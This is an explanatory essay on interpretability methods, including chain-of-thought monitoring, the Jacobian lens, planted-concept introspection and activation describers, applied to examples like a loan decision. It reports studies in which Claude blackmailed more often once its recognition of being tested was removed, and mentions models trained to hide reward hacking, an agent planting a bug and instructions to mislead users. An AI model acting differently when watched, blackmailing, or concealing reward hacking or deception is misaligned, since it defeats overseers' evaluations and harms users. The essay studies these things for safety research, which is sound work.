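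In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes published a paper on reading chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They recommended the practice as one safety measure among several, but called it imperfect and warned that future training methods could make chains of thought less informative. The chess results show one way this can happen, because rewarding only the answer can unintentionally weaken the connection between the reasoning and the choice.

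It is unclear whether models trained to reason at length are more faithful. Chua and Evans gave models an artificial hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time and other models only 7 per cent. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for a similar difference in loan decisions by comparing QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built on the same base. Of the 99 factors that significantly affected the reasoning model's decisions, its text cited all but three often enough to exceed the 30 per cent limit. The standard model's text did so for all but three of 107.

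Those figures are more encouraging than the examples of Miguel Garcia and the janitor, since they suggest that both models' reasoning mentions most of what affects their decisions. But many of the factors were ones any loan officer would discuss, and the three exceptions for each model included race or ethnicity, the kind of factor an applicant would have most reason to complain about.

How much a model discloses also depends on the task and the model, so an auditor who checks one model on one task learns little about others. In the loan task, good English raised approvals, but the reasoning seldom mentioned it. In a hiring task, it raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the reasoning cited it in 79 per cent of responses. In assessing university applicants, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned perceived minority status in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per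 cent for GPT-4.1.

All seven models in the study date from 2025, so a bank that uses a newer one would have to repeat the tests. If the model's chain of thought cites Lucie's debts, the bank can lower the debts in her file and see whether the decision changes over many runs. If the chain of thought doesn't mention her religion, that is almost no evidence that it didn't affect the decision, so the bank would have to vary her religion too.

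## Whether unspoken reasons can be read from a language model's hidden states

If a language model refuses Lucie a loan without mentioning her religion, its hidden states may still carry information about her religion. A researcher could train a probe to look for it, but only if she already suspected religion, and she would need a separate probe for each other factor. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method that doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular factor in advance. The method, called the Jacobian lens, turns a hidden state into a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to write, either next or later on.

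### From a hidden state to a list of words

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a text, the model has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns these numbers into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

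To build the lens, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to a hidden state in a given layer would change the final layer's states, both at the same token and at later tokens in the text. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts that resembled the model's training text:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(given layer, token t), for every t′ at or after t

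They could then apply J to any hidden state h from that layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table of weights for turning states into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities gives the list of words.

Ignoring the rescaling, suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers. On average, each unit of the first number adds 2 to the score for "debt" and nothing to the score for "job". Each unit of the second number subtracts 1 from "debt" and adds 3 to "job". For the state (4, 1), "debt" gets 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 and "job" gets 3, so "debt" comes first in the list.

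Averaging across prompts separates a state's usual effect from its effect in one prompt. If a prompt tells the model to answer "B" for anyone with heavy debts, a state that carries information about debts makes "B" more likely. In other prompts, the same state doesn't affect how likely "B" is, but it often makes "debt" more likely later. On average, the state therefore raises the probability of "debt" more than that of "B".

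An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies W directly to the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24 with the Jacobian lens, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens.

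The lens gives each token a direction in each layer, and moving a hidden state along that direction makes the token more likely. A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so adding up enough of these directions could produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that can be made by adding positive amounts of only a few token directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they mainly studied, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states.

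### Changing the spider to an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude correctly answered 8, and the lens returned "spider" in the middle layers. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word, so this is evidence that the hidden states encoded the concept. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states, changing nothing else. The answer changed to 6, which is evidence that Claude used the encoded concept to answer.

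In tests on 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8" and so changes the answer directly.

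Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers another explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely. But in his replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the country and swapping the answer were about equally effective for some prompts, so the simpler explanation may be correct in those cases.

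The researchers also tested whether the word directions matter more than whatever else the model encodes about a concept. They estimated each concept's full representation without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that involved the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this representation into parts inside and outside the J-space and swapped each part separately. In one task, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The other used questions like the one about the spider.

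| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer changes to fit the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own direction | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space produced most of the effect, even though it made up only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical concept's variance in the first task and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The last row suggests that the rest of the representation affects these answers mainly by changing what is in the J-space.

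A hidden state seems more likely to be a reason if it works like a premise, which can support different conclusions when combined with other information. Gurnee and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in a model's hidden states as it processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more parts of the network read from and write to these directions than ordinary ones. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so some of these states are much more like premises than others.

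In the experiment closest to a decision like Lucie's, a model chose between A and B. The prompt told the model that it had chosen A before and that the latest result had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice. The lens returned words such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the model's choice in both cases. This shows that the model used an unspoken state in deciding, but "switch" names the action it was going to take. Its reason for switching would be that the last result was bad, and the swap didn't test whether the model represented that.

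These experiments provide some evidence of representation. After the swap, the network processes the question as if ants spun webs, which is the kind of mistake Harding's criterion requires. But the researchers created that mistake, and the evidence would be stronger if they found a question that the model gets wrong without interference, read the wrong animal from its hidden states, and corrected the answer by swapping in the right one.

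### Present but unused, or used but absent

Finding a word with the lens doesn't show that the model used it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the lens returned "Spanish" whatever they asked the model to do with the passage. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states, Claude identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it didn't rely on the encoded word to choose its language. The results were similar for eight passages.

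The lens can also miss information that the model uses. To continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Claude did this well, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but didn't change where Claude broke the lines.

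The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When they did this over enough layers, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also did much worse at summarising and translating. Its performance on school mathematics fell far less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text. This is further evidence that a chain of thought can be part of a calculation.

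A loan decision may or may not use a model's J-space. A model may well use it to work out whether an applicant can afford the repayments, but if it has learned from thousands of past decisions to mark down applicants from certain postcodes, it might do so automatically, without the J-space, as it does when breaking lines. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

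Suppose a researcher applies the lens to the loan files for which changing the applicant's religion changed the decision. If the lens returns a religion, and swapping it for another in the hidden state changes the decision again, the model used that state. If the swap doesn't change the decision, the religion the lens returned may have played no part in it, just as "Spanish" played no part in how Claude continued the passage. If no religious word appears, she learns very little, because she already knows from the decisions that religion mattered.

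Even a revealing word may have nothing to do with the output being explained. Another team had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this. The lens returned "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's answers, even to neutral questions like "What is 17 times 23?" These words are good evidence that the training left a trace, but they don't explain why the answer is 391.

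### Unspoken words that change behaviour

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude acts as an email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut Claude down that day. The test is meant to show whether Claude will blackmail him. Before Claude had written anything, the lens returned "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

To find out whether recognising a test affected what Claude did, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from its hidden states. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. This is good evidence that recognising the test affected Claude's behaviour, though the directions may represent more than the suspicion of a test. In most of the altered runs, Claude still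 refused and wrote that blackmail was wrong. It may therefore have had two reasons to refuse, either of which would have been enough.

A training experiment tested the connection between what a model would say and what it does. The researchers took 10,000 unfinished tasks and interrupted each with a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. The original model answered using Anthropic's principles, and the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to produce these answers without seeing the principles. They didn't train it on continuing the tasks.

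They then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug and planted it in the code. In the other, it had hidden instructions to mislead a user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk. The scores run from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, without the ethical words |
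|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Instructions to mislead a user | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After the training, the lens returned words such as "ethical" and "truth" more often, even though nobody had asked the model to reflect. Removing the directions for such words from the trained model undid most of the improvement in the first test and part of it in the second. Removing them from the untrained model made no difference in the first test but raised its score from 0.38 to 0.48 in the second, so some of the effect in the second test was unrelated to the new training.

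This is the paper's strongest evidence that the explanations a model could give and the processing it doesn't put into words share some of the same states. The model also became more honest, as the words would lead us to expect, and a reason should help explain such a change. But the result is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show what the model represented about honesty in any one of them. A state that makes the word "honest" more likely may not represent that leaving out the invented bug would be dishonest.

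Another experiment resembles the one in which people explained why they had chosen a photograph they hadn't chosen. Gurnee and colleagues found pairs of options between which Claude had a clear preference, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then began Claude's answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately after that option, the lens returned "BUT" in capitals, yet in 88 per cent of cases Claude argued for the option anyway. Those arguments are post-hoc narration, since the researchers had put the option there. The "BUT" suggests that the hidden states contained a sign of conflict that didn't appear in the text, although the researchers didn't test whether removing it would change anything.

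### What a list of words leaves out

Each direction in the lens stands for a single token, so the lens has no direction for a concept without a one-token name. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in text the model will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to combine them. Some concepts may be spread over many words or be missing altogether. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's word lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

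The lack of structure is a bigger problem for anyone looking for reasons. If the lens returns "debt", "religion" and "reject" for Lucie's file, the model might be rejecting her because of her debts, or registering that it shouldn't reject her because of her religion. Chalmers made the same point about a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active. A researcher can test by intervention whether each word makes rejection more likely, but the list doesn't show how the words are related.

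The same concept can have different effects in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues adapted tests that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggested in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* In one, a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The model had to name the implied country in one task and a different country in the other. Removing "France" from the later layers of the J-space made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. So in the earlier layers, the state for "France" helped the model avoid saying it.

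Dehaene and Naccache find the parallels with deliberate human thought impressive, but they note that people can report only some of what goes on in their heads and often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect the J-space has a similar limit, though they say there isn't yet enough evidence. They cite Anthropic's earlier work on addition, in which the model's account of its method had little to do with how it got the result. If "carry" had appeared in the J-space while Claude was describing the school method, that would show only that the explanation came from the J-space.

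The replications so far support the basic method more than the details. Nanda says his work on Qwen reproduced the core claims. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but is less sure about its finer properties. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses. The article on Gemma reproduced only the reading of "spiders", which is evidence that the model encodes the concept but not that it uses it. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

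### Asking about a planted concept

Researchers can also ask a model what is in its hidden states. Normally they wouldn't know whether its answer was correct, but they can check it if they plant a concept there first. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the hidden states that a word produced, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's hidden states in a new conversation. He told the model that he might do this and asked whether it noticed anything.

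The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 control trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything. To check that planting a concept didn't just make the model more likely to say yes, he also asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model often reported that something was there before it had written the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

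Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on reasons. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also added the concept of bread to its earlier hidden states, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent an explanation. So its reply depended partly on information about its earlier states that an onlooker wouldn't have. But the explanation was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

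Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Sonnet 4.5, planting concepts while the model read the question. The model named the concept in most trials when they planted the part of it inside the J-space, but seldom when they planted the part outside. When they switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that best pass J-space information between tokens, the rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies planted concepts in different ways.

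They also found a way to produce a false report. Without planting a thought, they began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already returned while the model was reading the question. The report therefore matched something in the hidden states but gave a false account of how "elephant" got there.

A loan model that reliably detects concepts planted in its hidden states might still be unable to report why it refused Lucie a loan. It would have to identify which of many naturally occurring states affected the decision, and these may be much weaker than a planted one. A researcher could test whether the model can report what caused a decision by planting "debt" in some runs and "job" in others, keeping only the runs in which the planted concept changed the decision, and asking the model for its reason.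 Correct answers would show that it can in those cases, provided that it doesn't name the same concepts when planting them made no difference.

### A second model that describes the first

The third approach is to train another language model to translate hidden states into sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained models to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. The answers could sometimes reveal things that researchers had trained into the other model, such as facts about an invented person, even when the text that model was reading didn't mention them. A more recent design, the natural-language autoencoder, uses two models. The first describes a hidden state in words, the second tries to rebuild the state from that description, and both are trained to make the rebuilt state closely match the original.

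A sentence can express what a list of words can't, for instance that the debts counted against Lucie and her steady job counted in her favour. But a describer is a language model that has learned what loan officers usually say. If it can tell from a hidden state that the model is reading about large debts and is about to refuse, it can give a post-hoc explanation such as "the model is refusing because the debts are too high" without any information about what caused the refusal.

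In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues examined whether the descriptions one language model generates from another's hidden states convey anything beyond the text that the other model was given. They found that methods could do well on existing tests without access to those hidden states. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model rather than in the model being described.

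Rebuilding the hidden state is a stricter test, but a description can pass it and still omit a reason. In the experiment with sports, the part of a concept that affected the answer made up only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, so a description that captured only the rest would still allow a very close match. The two models might also develop a code in which words carry information beyond their ordinary meaning, as the selector did with film reviews. A researcher could check for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and seeing whether the second model can still rebuild the states.

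In a forum comment, Viswanath reports another check, planting the parts of concepts that lie outside the J-space into a model's hidden states. The model reported that nothing was there, while a natural-language autoencoder named the concept almost every time. If this holds up, such autoencoders can read information that the model can't report. The result is informal, though, and naming a strong planted concept is much easier than explaining a decision.

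A better test would use two loan models that make the same decisions on a set of files for different reasons. Researchers could train one to rely on debts and the other on postcodes, then choose applicants like Lucie, who have large debts and a low-scoring postcode and whom both models refuse. They would give the describer hidden states from one model, without saying which, and ask why that model refused the applicant. A describer that used only the contents of the file would be right about half the time, and would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 right.

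The researchers would also need to intervene on each model to confirm that it still used the factor they had trained it to use. If a description cited Lucie's postcode, removing the hidden state that represents it should change the decision, at least when her debts alone wouldn't have led to the same decision.

### Networks without a vocabulary

None of these methods applies directly to Leela or SmartCredit. Nobody can ask Leela about a planted concept, because it outputs only a move and an estimate of its chances. Researchers could train a describer on its hidden states, but they would have to connect those states with chess terms, perhaps through human commentary. The describer could then easily repeat what a commentator would say about the position.

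A version of the lens for Leela would return moves instead of words. Leela evaluates one position in a single pass, so the lens would have no later outputs to include in its average. It would show which moves a hidden state favours in the current position, but not whether the state represents a rook giving mate two moves later.

SmartCredit has only one output, so the lens would give only the average effect of each hidden unit on the score. In the toy network with the formula 710 − 30a − 10b, it would return −30 for the first unit and −10 for the second. Lucie's hidden state was (4, 4), so the lens would correctly attribute a loss of 160 points to it, but the result would not include her debts.
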